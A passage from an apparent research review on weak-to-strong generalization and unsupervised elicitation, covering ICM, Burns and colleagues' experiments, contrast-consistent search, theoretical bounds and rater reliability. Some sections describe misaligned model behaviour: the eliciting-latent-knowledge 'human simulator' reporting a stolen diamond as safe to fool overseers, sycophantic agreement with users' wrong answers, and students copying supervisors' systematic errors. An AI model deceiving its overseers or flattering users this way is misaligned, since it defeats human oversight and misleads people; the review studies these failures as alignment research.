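Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one label when its prompt contains all the other labels. The sum is at most zero, and it is close to zero when every label is easy to predict.

One way to achieve this is to label everything "True". ICM therefore subtracts a penalty, I(D), which counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The rules are simple: two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B is not better than A. The full score is

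U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the arithmetic works.

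| Labels for statements 1–4 | Pattern | Probability of each label given the others | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | Harmlessness | 0.9 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | Harmlessness reversed | 0.6 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| False, True, True, False | No single concept | 0.2 | −322 | 0 | −322 |
| True, True, True, True | Everything is true | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

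The first labelling beats the second because the statements contain the word "harmless", which the model associates more with honesty than with lying. The third mixes the two patterns, so no label helps to predict the rest. The fourth scores highest despite a penalty of 4 for its two contradictory pairs, each of which the formula counts in both orders. In practice, Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

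There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, favouring those with a logical link to examples that already have labels. It can also return to an earlier example and relabel it.
3. It chooses the label that the model considers most probable given the current labels.
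4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it compares the consistent ways of labelling the pair and picks the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has fallen by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search keeps a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time when T is 10, but only 37% when T is 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels or put them in its prompt as solved examples.

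### Truthfulness, mathematics and helpfulness

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model judged whether an answer was correct. In GSM8K, it judged solutions to school maths problems. In Alpaca, it judged which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. They used an 8-billion-parameter base Llama model for GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter one for the other two. The figures below are for fine-tuned models, except those for the bare prompts.

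| Task | Bare prompt | Labels from ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | Best external labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | about 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | about 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (gold) |
| Helpfulness (Alpaca) | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |

The ICM results suggest that the models represented all three concepts, and that bare prompts failed to draw them out. The results from bare prompts alone would suggest that the models hardly represent them.

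How well the models learned depended on which labels were wrong, not only on how many. Prompts with ICM's labels did substantially better than prompts with correct labels that had been given random errors until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The paper's suggested explanation is that ICM's labels, including the mistakes, fit the model's own version of the concept better. The search was also fairly robust to bad initial labels. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all of them were wrong.

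### Simpler methods on the same data

Later work makes these results look less remarkable. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of ICM matter. Its simplest method, putting a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a bare prompt and a prompt full of gold-labelled examples.

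Random labels contain no information about which answer is right, so they cannot have taught the model the concept. The examples probably clarified the task and the answer format. This is a serious problem for using the bare prompt to measure salience, since much of what looks like a missing concept may be confusion about the task. Donoway and colleagues make a related distinction in their theory, where learning the answer format produces an early gain separate from acquiring the capability.

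A better method corrected contradictions among the model's predictions, then gave the predictions back to the model as solved examples for a second round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without directly maximizing mutual predictability. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the method may still maximize it indirectly, because the model predicts each new label from earlier ones.

They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA experiment. The consistency rule used the gold labels, because it forced answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if they shared a gold label. For example, the listed answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government include London, Rome and Moscow. These are all wrong, so the rule gave them the same label, and a model that correctly labeled one obvious error would automatically label the others correctly.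 The 90.9% for truthfulness is therefore probably too high. The rules for the other two tasks do not have this flaw.

Matching gold labels is also less impressive because the original experiments used only about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 examples from GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly ten points. Their unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to near chance. They think training at this scale teaches the model something new as well as eliciting what it already knew. They did not test ICM itself at that size, partly because the compute it needs rises with the square of the number of examples.

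They had trouble reproducing ICM even on small datasets. With the official code and original settings, its label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished labelling 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. The simpler methods also support the broader finding that these concepts are easy to elicit, so that finding does not depend on ICM.

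### Helpfulness without preference labels

The Alpaca result matters most for the puzzle about human preferences. The model trained on its own labels agreed with the test judgements more often than the one trained on crowd workers' labels. If base models represented helpfulness poorly, the human labels should have given a large advantage. On the same dataset, Shrivastava and colleagues found that even a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of its accuracy with many gold-labelled examples.

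The comparison with crowd labels was not quite even, however, because each training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority verdict of four. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors and preferences, so the human-supervised model learned from noisier labels than those used to score it. Training it on majority verdicts too would have been fairer and might have erased the 2.5-point lead. The test set also has only 933 comparisons, so an accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of test examples alone.

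An accuracy of 68% is not very high, and gold labels raised performance by about another ten points on large training sets. A reasonable reading is that base models already have a rough concept of a helpful reply that is very easy to elicit, and that they then learn finer points of what these raters preferred from the labels. This is evidence against the idea that preferences transfer badly because models barely represent them, but it doesn't show that models represent preferences crisply.

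Wen, Ankner and colleagues then trained an assistant from the base model behind Claude 4 Sonnet. The original search needs all the labelled examples to fit in one prompt, and Anthropic lists long inputs as one of the search's main limitations. They therefore used a variant that divides the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on the labels for all parts but one, relabels the part left out, and repeats. They applied it to 5,000 pairs of outputs, with the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They used the resulting labels to train a reward model, and used that model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

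The two assistants scored about the same on average. The unsupervised one did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code. We would expect the reverse if definite answers were always easier to elicit than preferences, although the researchers suspect the human labels were better for maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, so they don't show that people would have rated the assistants equally.

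In a direct test with Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, the unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than the human-supervised one. On the two hardest test sets, the human-supervised model reached 66% while most of the others were close to chance. People still chose the words "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" for the unsupervised version. ICM used the model's interpretation of those words, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues say humans would need to check whether such an interpretation is the intended one.

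### A concept that people can barely apply

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also wanted a task on which models do much better than people. They asked which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be by the man. The gold labels came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five human annotators reached only 60% on a sample of 100 test pairs. ICM reached about 80%, as did training on gold labels.

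How hard people find a concept to judge is therefore a poor guide to how salient it is in a model. A model can have a usable concept of something that people find hard to judge, presumably because pretraining includes far more text than anyone could read. This is encouraging for weak supervision, which is meant for tasks where the supervisor's judgement is unreliable.

ICM may have contributed little, though. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% on this task with a bare prompt, roughly ten points more than the original paper reported. Gold-labelled examples gave them about 78%, which leaves a gap of only about three points to close. They are not sure why their baseline was higher, but prompt differences may be part of the reason. The original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word.

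A few examples with random labels helped on the other three tasks, but on author gender they made the model significantly worse than it was with a bare prompt. Author gender therefore looks highly salient with a bare prompt and much less so with the examples. If such a small change in the prompt can change the result this much, a single prompted score is weak evidence about what a model represents.

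### A preference for the sun

Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed a task that should be impossible for ICM, to show its limits. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word. They then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which poem was better, without mentioning the sun in the instructions. ICM did no better than guessing.

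Wen, Ankner and colleagues conclude that ICM cannot elicit a concept that is not salient to the pretrained model. But a 70-billion-parameter model surely represents whether a poem contains the word "sun". A linear probe would very likely find it, and a handful of labelled pairs might reveal the rule. Nothing led the model to connect that property with the words "better poem".

The word "salience" tends to cover both how easily labels can draw a concept out of a model and whether the model would choose that concept by default from the task description. The sun preference is probably easy to draw out with labels, but the model certainly wouldn't choose it by default. ICM has no labels, so it depends on the model's default choice. Weak-to-strong training provides labels, so a private or unusual preference could be impossible for ICM to find but still easy to convey through a weak supervisor.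 Nobody in these studies tried the sun task with weak labels, although the experiment would be easy to run.

Most people's preferences about chatbot replies are somewhere in between. A model can roughly infer them from the word "helpful", but a company's instructions to its raters may contain rules that are as arbitrary to the model as a liking for the sun. Labels would have to supply those rules.

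### Measuring salience before training

If the only evidence that a concept is salient is that a method elicited it, then using salience to explain why the method worked is circular. Wen, Ankner and colleagues did predict the failure with the sun poems beforehand, but they based that prediction on common sense rather than a measurement.

The difficulty is clearer in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which added irrelevant cues to maths solutions and asked models to identify the correct solutions. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most salient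 of these cues, which is plausible, but their evidence for the ranking is the size of the same drops that the ranking is meant to explain.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, come closest to avoiding this circularity, because they measured salience separately and then used it to predict the result of fine-tuning. Their models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. At first, every grammatical training sentence also had a second, irrelevant property. For example, in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the verb agrees with its subject but also comes right after a singular noun. The second property is a rival concept, meaning one that fits the training labels about as well as the target does. The researchers then added ungrammatical sentences that had only the rival property, such as the same sentence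 with "wounds", and recorded how many the model needed before it reliably used the target.

For each of 20 such pairs, they had also measured how easy the two properties were to extract, using description length. Their predictor was the ratio

relative extractability = description length of the rival / description length of the target

which is high when the target is the easier of the two. The higher it was, the fewer corrective examples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the target was the easier property to extract, models often learned it even if the training data gave no reason to prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later reported the same kind of bias in models trained by reinforcement learning.

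This is good evidence that salience can be more than another word for success. But the models were small by today's standards, and grammatical agreement is a much more definite concept than helpfulness. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown a causal link. To measure salience, they trained all of the model's parameters to detect each property, rather than training a probe on a frozen model, so the measurement was itself a kind of trial fine-tuning. It also required accurate labels for both the target and the rival, so somebody had to identify the rival first.

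Scoring a prompt, training a probe and counting how many labels a model needs all require gold labels. This is the main obstacle to using such measures where weak supervision would matter most, because there are no gold labels when nobody can judge the answers reliably. Mutual predictability can still be measured without them, but it only shows that the labels follow some pattern the model picks up easily, which may be the target concept or a rival one.

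Theory does not remove this problem. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a group of methods closely related to ICM. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together, which is the sum

log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

ICM's score is a variant in which each label depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision in these methods comes from pretraining, which makes some sets of answers much more probable than others. They prove a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The bound is highest when the model's probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. This explains the sun poems well, since nothing in ordinary text makes "contains the word sun" a likely meaning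 of "better". But to check how close the probabilities are for a new concept, a researcher would need a sample of correct answers.

A model's confidence doesn't help much either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. Ideally, a method would give the maths solutions extreme scores and the political claims middling ones. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, where 50% would mean the method was equally decisive about both. Every unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. A model can therefore sort contested claims into "true" and "false" about as decisively as it marks arithmetic, so the scores would not show which claims have an agreed answer.

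These measurements can be made for concepts with gold labels, and a useful test would apply several of them to many target concepts before any weak training. Yao and colleagues' study of pretraining snapshots compared probe accuracy with the student's performance, but for only one type of target. None of these studies ranked a range of concepts by salience in advance and then compared the ranking with PGR.

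## How a student chooses between concepts that fit the same labels

Weak labels rarely fit only one concept. If people usually prefer longer replies, labels meant to convey "this reply is more helpful" also fit "this reply is longer", and a student could learn either. One simple way to think about which it learns is as Bayesian inference. Before training, the student has a prior, which means it leans towards some concepts more than others, depending on how salient they are to it. Each label is then evidence for the concepts that predicted it and against those that did not.

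### A worked example

Suppose the target and the length rival disagree on 20% of comparisons, and the student starts with odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in favour of the target. Suppose also that it allows for a labelling error rate of 20%, so it expects labels to match the true concept 80% of the time. After a number of labels,

log odds for the target = 5 + sum of log(P(label | target) / P(label | rival))

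Where the two concepts predict the same label, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the label doesn't help separate them. Where they disagree, a label that matches the target adds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 nats (the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms), and a label that matches the rival subtracts the same amount.

Now suppose the weak supervisor is partial to long replies, and its labels match the rival on 65% of the disputed comparisons. The average change per label is

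0.2 × (0.35 − 0.65) × 1.386 = −0.083 nats

At that rate, the target's lead of 5 nats is gone after about 60 labels. Chance matters a lot at that point, because the standard deviation is almost 5 nats. After 1,000 labels it hardly matters, because the log odds average −78 with a standard deviation of 19. If the labels had instead matched the target on 75% of the disputed comparisons, each one would have added an average of 0.139 nats to the target's lead, so more labels would have helped.

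The table adds a supervisor whose errors are spread evenly over all comparisons.

| Supervisor | Accuracy where the concepts agree | Accuracy where they disagree | Overall accuracy | Average change per label | Average log odds after 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial to long replies | 80% | 35% | 71% | −0.083 | −11.6 |
| Random errors only | 71% | 71% | 71% | +0.116 | +28.3 |
| Usually right on disputed items | 80% | 75% | 79% | +0.139 | +32.7 |

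The first two supervisors are equally accurate, but the student learns the rival from the first and the target from the second. The second makes only random errors, while the first also makes systematic errors, whose pattern a student could learn. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a supervisor's labels will convey. That depends on how often the supervisor is right on the items that separate the target from a salient rival.

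A student can have a positive PGR even if it learned the wrong concept. A student that learned only to pick the longer reply would match the target on 80% of comparisons, compared with 71% for the first supervisor. If the ceiling were 100%, its PGR would be (80 − 71) / (100 − 71) = 0.31.

A neural network does not literally carry out this calculation. It can learn a blend of two concepts, and nobody has measured the prior odds for a real student. But the example suggests, testably, that extra labels should help when errors are random and hurt when errors follow a rule the student can easily learn. The grammar experiments of Lovering and colleagues are consistent with this, since models needed fewer corrective examples when the target was easier to extract than its rival.

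### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters. For each of several language datasets, they flipped just enough gold labels to match the accuracy of a real weak supervisor. They varied only which labels they flipped, choosing them at random or taking those for the longest texts, the shortest texts, the texts on which a strong model trained on gold labels was least confident, or the texts which that model got right with the most confidence.

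PGR varied greatly between these sets of labels, even though they were equally accurate. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on labels from a real weak model often improved at first and then began to reproduce its errors. Students learned to reproduce the errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest texts, which is a very easy rule to learn.

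A second experiment shows more clearly what the student keeps and what it discards. Burns and colleagues ran simple science questions from SciQ through a language model, saved its activations, and trained linear classifiers on them instead of fine-tuning the model. Each weak supervisor could use only the first *k* activations, while the student could use all of them, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 gold-labelled examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

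With these labels, the student barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead used gold labels with the same number of random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels from a supervisor with 300 activations. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

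A linear classifier is much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, so this example shows the principle but not how strongly it applies in practice. Burns and colleagues also warn against being reassured by the results with random errors, because human mistakes are unlikely to be random.

### Copying the supervisor

The rule the supervisor followed fits the labels better than either the target or length. If the supervisor is a fixed program, a student that reproduces it exactly will predict every label. On labels from the first supervisor in the table, this rule gains an average of 0.625 nats per label over the target. Starting from odds of e⁵⁰ against it, it would become as likely as the target after 80 labels. With 10,000 labels, its advantage would be about 6,250 nats.

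If students behaved like this, they would always end up copying their supervisors. They do not, presumably because the exact quirks of another neural network are very complicated to describe, so copying them has a very low prior probability. When the supervisor's errors are random, they follow no rule, so a student could only memorize them.

Students partly learn to copy their supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that naive students' agreement with their supervisors on test examples was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so the students must have shared some of the supervisors' mistakes. On the ChatGPT comparisons, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then started to fall well before the end of a single pass through the data. Every example was still new at that point, so the student was learning something general about the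 supervisor's errors rather than overfitting in the ordinary way, by memorizing examples it had seen several times.

Larger students copied these errors less than smaller ones did. If capacity limited copying, larger students should have copied more, since they have more capacity to fit any labels. A plausible explanation based on the prior is that the target becomes more salient as models grow, while a small model's mistakes remain just as awkward to describe. Burns and colleagues conclude more narrowly that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

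The confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions, further reduced how often the student copied the supervisor, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. For large differences in model size, using gold labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points with naive training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. In a few cases, the student matched the gold labels more often than the weak labels it was trained on. In Bayesian terms, the confidence loss strengthens the student's prior. This helps if the student already favors the target concept, but if it favors a salient rival, the loss should reinforce that just as much.

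Burns and colleagues also made copying the weak supervisor trivially easy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated its answer and asked what the student thought. The training labels and the target stayed the same. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is good evidence that the outcome depends on how easily the student can represent the supervisor's answer, and not just on which labels are wrong.

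### The human simulator

Alignment theorists raised the same worry before anyone ran these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while making the camera show that it is still there. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must represent the tampering in some form.

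The developers therefore train a second component, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator translates what the AI represents about the vault into terms people understand. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Both are right about obvious thefts, but the human simulator would say the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

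If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters fit the data equally well, and which one the student learns depends on the prior. Even one labeling mistake makes the human simulator fit better, because it makes the same mistake. Correct labels favor the other reporter only if some of the training cases would normally fool people.

This thought experiment is deliberately pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, without estimating how likely it is. The laboratory results are milder, since small models' errors are hard to copy. However, people's errors may be much easier for a future model to copy. The experiment in which the prompt contained the supervisor's answer may therefore be a better guide to human supervision than the main results.

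### When the training signal cannot separate the candidates

Research on finding knowledge in models without any labels shows what happens when the prior has to do all the work. One early method, contrast-consistent search, poses each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a linear probe on the model's activations. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true, it minimizes

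(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second requires the probe to be confident. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not favor truth over any other yes-or-no property of a question. For any such property *h*, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The result therefore depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

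The researchers confirmed this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes were meant to detect whether a review was positive. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many probes had learned to tell the two words apart. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

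Correct labels don't always lead a student to the intended concept. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) fine-tuned reward models with 30 billion parameters to judge which of two replies followed an instruction better, then tested them on 69 shifts to a different kind of material. Each score was the share a model got right of the examples it was capable of getting right. The average was 85% on large shifts, such as from English to Spanish or from easy puzzles to hard ones. But it was 53%, or about chance, on tests designed to separate following instructions from rival concepts, such as agreeing with the user. Larger models did better on the first kind of test but not on the second.

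The reward models seemed to rate replies higher when they resembled internet text. They would have scored better overall if the task had been to predict how likely a reply was to appear in the pretraining data. The training data contained too few cases where a good reply differed from a typical one. Bad labels could not have been the cause, because no weak supervisor was involved.

Canavan and colleagues ran similar experiments with irrelevant cues. Each maths question came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added a cue to one of the two at random, so the cue didn't indicate which was correct. They tested prompting methods and linear probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using either no labels or labels from a much easier task. As described earlier, a character's agreement usually reduced accuracy far more than extra punctuation or a change of tense did.

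Two further datasets allowed a more direct comparison between competing concepts. One contained fact-checked political statements, labeled separately for factual accuracy and political stance. Every method mostly returned stance when prompted for it. When prompted for accuracy, the methods still mostly returned stance, except for one group that pooled the votes of many probes. The other dataset contained comments from news sites. When prompted to identify sexually explicit comments, all but one of the methods tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness.

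Canavan and colleagues attribute these results to salience. For the political statements, a lack of knowledge may also contribute. A model can infer a statement's political stance from its wording, but checking the facts requires outside knowledge that a model of this size may not have.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so nobody yet knows whether weak labels would fix these failures, but the worked example suggests that they could help a great deal. A cue assigned at random disagrees with the target on half of all items. Labels from a supervisor with 71% accuracy and purely random errors would then favour the target by 0.29 nats per label, enough to overturn odds of e⁵ for the cue after about 17 labels. That would no longer hold if the cue also influenced the supervisor, as a character's stated opinion might.

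### What the theory requires

Several mathematical results give conditions under which a student will improve on its labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) considers examples that each have a single correct label and "neighbours", such as paraphrases. The intuition is that if a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that treats neighbours alike can't fit the mistake without getting the neighbours wrong too.

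Two quantities make this precise. Let α be the share of wrong labels within a class, such as positive reviews. Let *c* measure how well the right and wrong labels are mixed together: if a student is reliably correct on a share *u* of the correctly labelled examples, the neighbours of those examples must include at least a share *c* × *u* of the wrongly labelled ones. Then, provided the student fits the labels reasonably well,

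student's true error ≤ (2α / (1 − 2α)) × N + D + α(1 − 1.5c)

where *N* is the share of examples on which the student gives some neighbour a different answer, and *D* is the share on which it disagrees with the weak labels. Consider a student that has learned the target perfectly and always treats neighbours alike. For that student, *N* is 0 and *D* is α, so the bound is α(2 − 1.5c). This is lower than the supervisor's error only if *c* is greater than two thirds.

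Lang and colleagues checked this on film reviews with a crude supervisor, which labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. For negative reviews, *c* was about 0.85, and the supervisor was wrong on 11% of them and the student on 4%. For positive reviews, *c* was about 0.50, and the supervisor was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. As the theory predicts, the student improved on the supervisor only where *c* was high, but the supervisor was also much more accurate on the negative reviews, which could account for some of the difference.

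Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, come closest to the idea of a prior and evidence. They treat a language model as a mixture of concepts,

P(y | x) = α₁P₁(y | x) + α₂P₂(y | x) + …

where α*ₖ* is now the prior weight on concept *k*. The target is one of these concepts. The weak supervisor applies the right concept but does so badly, either because its answers are noisy or because its version of the concept is distorted.

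They first prove that naive fine-tuning cannot fully recover the target from a distorted supervisor, because in their model it only blends the supervisor's bias with that of the original strong model. Their alternative is to refine the labels. They put *m* weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, have the model answer the remaining training questions itself, and fine-tune it on the *n* new answers. Up to a constant factor, the student's error is then at most

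dσ²/n + sum over rivals of (α_rival / α_target) × e^(−mρ)

where *d* is the number of input dimensions and σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers. Each rival starts with its prior odds against the target, and these shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, at a rate ρ that is slower for worse supervisors.

This formula is nearly the same as the one in the worked example, except that the evidence always favours the target. That is because Somerstep and colleagues represent each concept as a direction and assume that the distorted supervisor's direction is at right angles to every concept except the target. The supervisor may be inaccurate, but its errors never favour a rival concept. The supervisor biased towards long replies breaks this assumption.

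One of their experiments also uses a target that is unusually easy to separate from the supervisor's mistakes. Small models taught GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate, and GPT-4o graded the replies for content and style on a scale of 1 to 10. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the supervisor, the student trained on refined labels scored 7.07 for content and 7.85 for style on questions that invite misconceptions. The student trained by bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 scored 3.12 for content and 7.87 for style, so it learned the style but lost much of its accuracy. A strong model can easily infer "answer like a pirate" from examples with wrong facts, because talking like a pirate is unrelated to getting facts wrong.

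Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study reward models in particular. They assume that the true reward is a sum of parts,

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + …

where each direction θ*ₖ* belongs to a different task. Pretraining has shown the strong model which *s*-dimensional region contains the target's direction, but not the direction itself. The weak supervisor specializes in the target task. Awano and Suzuki prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, on the order of s^(3/2) training steps are enough to turn a constant fraction of the student's relevant neurons almost exactly towards the target. The number depends on the size of the small region and not on the much larger space around it, which is a precise version of the claim that labels only need to elicit what pretraining supplied.

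In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional region, the relevant neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target (1 is perfect) if they began with enough alignment and met the theorem's sign condition. Neurons for a second, related task stayed in place. With ordinary fine-tuning on labels for the target task, they drifted towards the target, which would damage the student's other abilities.

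However, the theorem does little to explain how a student chooses between concepts that fit the same labels. It assumes that the supervisor's neurons already point almost exactly at the target, and it guarantees the student no better accuracy than the supervisor's. In this model, the student outperforms the supervisor because it keeps its other abilities, not necessarily because it represents the target better. The proof also covers only the directions the student learns, not the final reward it computes from them.

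### Assumptions that preferences are likely to break

All three theories make assumptions that human preferences may not satisfy. The bound from Lang and colleagues requires a single correct label for every example, but there isn't one when raters split evenly between two replies. It also requires the student to treat neighbouring examples alike. But when two replies are almost equally good, a small rewording can change which is better, and a student that ignored the rewording would then be wrong.

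Systematic errors cause a further difficulty. If the supervisor wrongly prefers a long reply, it will probably also prefer most paraphrases of that reply, since they are long too. Wrongly labelled examples will then have mostly wrongly labelled neighbours, which makes *c* small, and the guarantee no longer holds. A rule that depends on one word, such as "horrible", is less of a problem because a paraphrase can easily leave that word out.

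The assumption that a supervisor never leans towards a rival concept seems the least realistic. Length, a confident tone and agreement with the user tend to go along with helpfulness and are easier to judge, so a small model is likely to rely on them. A hurried person is likely to do the same, in which case the gold labels may share the bias. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) allows for such cases by giving the student's error separate terms for label noise and for spurious correlations, such as the one between length and helpfulness.

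Finally, the strong model must already represent the target concept with reasonable weight. If a company gives its raters arbitrary rules whose prior weight is close to zero, the model needs many more examples, according to the formula from Somerstep and colleagues.

None of these studies measured its conditions on a preference dataset. *c* would be a good one to measure first, since a researcher with gold labels could estimate it by paraphrasing the replies and rerunning the weak supervisor on them.

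### Describing the supervisor to the student

If the student mistakes the supervisor's bias for part of the target, one remedy is to give the bias a separate explanation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator, such as how easily it is persuaded, to each training prompt. After training, the prompt instead describes an ideal evaluator that the model has never encountered. The hope is that the model will have learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator and will extend that pattern to the ideal one.

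One experiment tested this on one-digit addition. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was given a sum and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of *s* for agreeing, where *s* was a level of suggestibility between 0.5 and 1.5. If *s* was spread evenly over that range and the model didn't know its value, honesty and agreement earned the same average reward when the user was wrong, so the reward did not favor the target (honesty) over the rival (agreement).

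Models trained without a description of the evaluator often accepted wrong answers, with a false-positive rate of 47.9%. Descriptions that did not match the actual rewards made no real difference. When the training descriptions were accurate and suggestibility was set to zero at test time, the rate fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages, and the training runs differed widely. Six of the nine learned to respond strongly to the description, and the other three remained sycophantic.

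In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on politically slanted articles. Labelling each article with its slant and then asking for unbiased writing at test time raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model scored 82.0% before fine-tuning, so the labels offset only part of the drop. The grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

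Both experiments depend on the researchers knowing the evaluator's bias, which they did because they built it in. If real raters favoured long replies and nobody had noticed, describing how easily they are persuaded would not remove the preference for length.

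## What rater agreement measures and what it limits

People supply the gold labels for preferences, and they often disagree about which reply is better. Preferences transferred badly in the 2023 study, possibly because these noisy labels lowered PGR. The mathematics of noisy ratings, which psychologists worked out more than a century ago, supports only part of that explanation.

### True scores and errors

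Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical model in psychometrics, treats every score as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the true score and E is the error. The true score is the average that an item would get from endlessly many interchangeable raters. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero, that they are unrelated to the true scores, and that errors in separate ratings are unrelated to each other. The variance of the observed scores is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and

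reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

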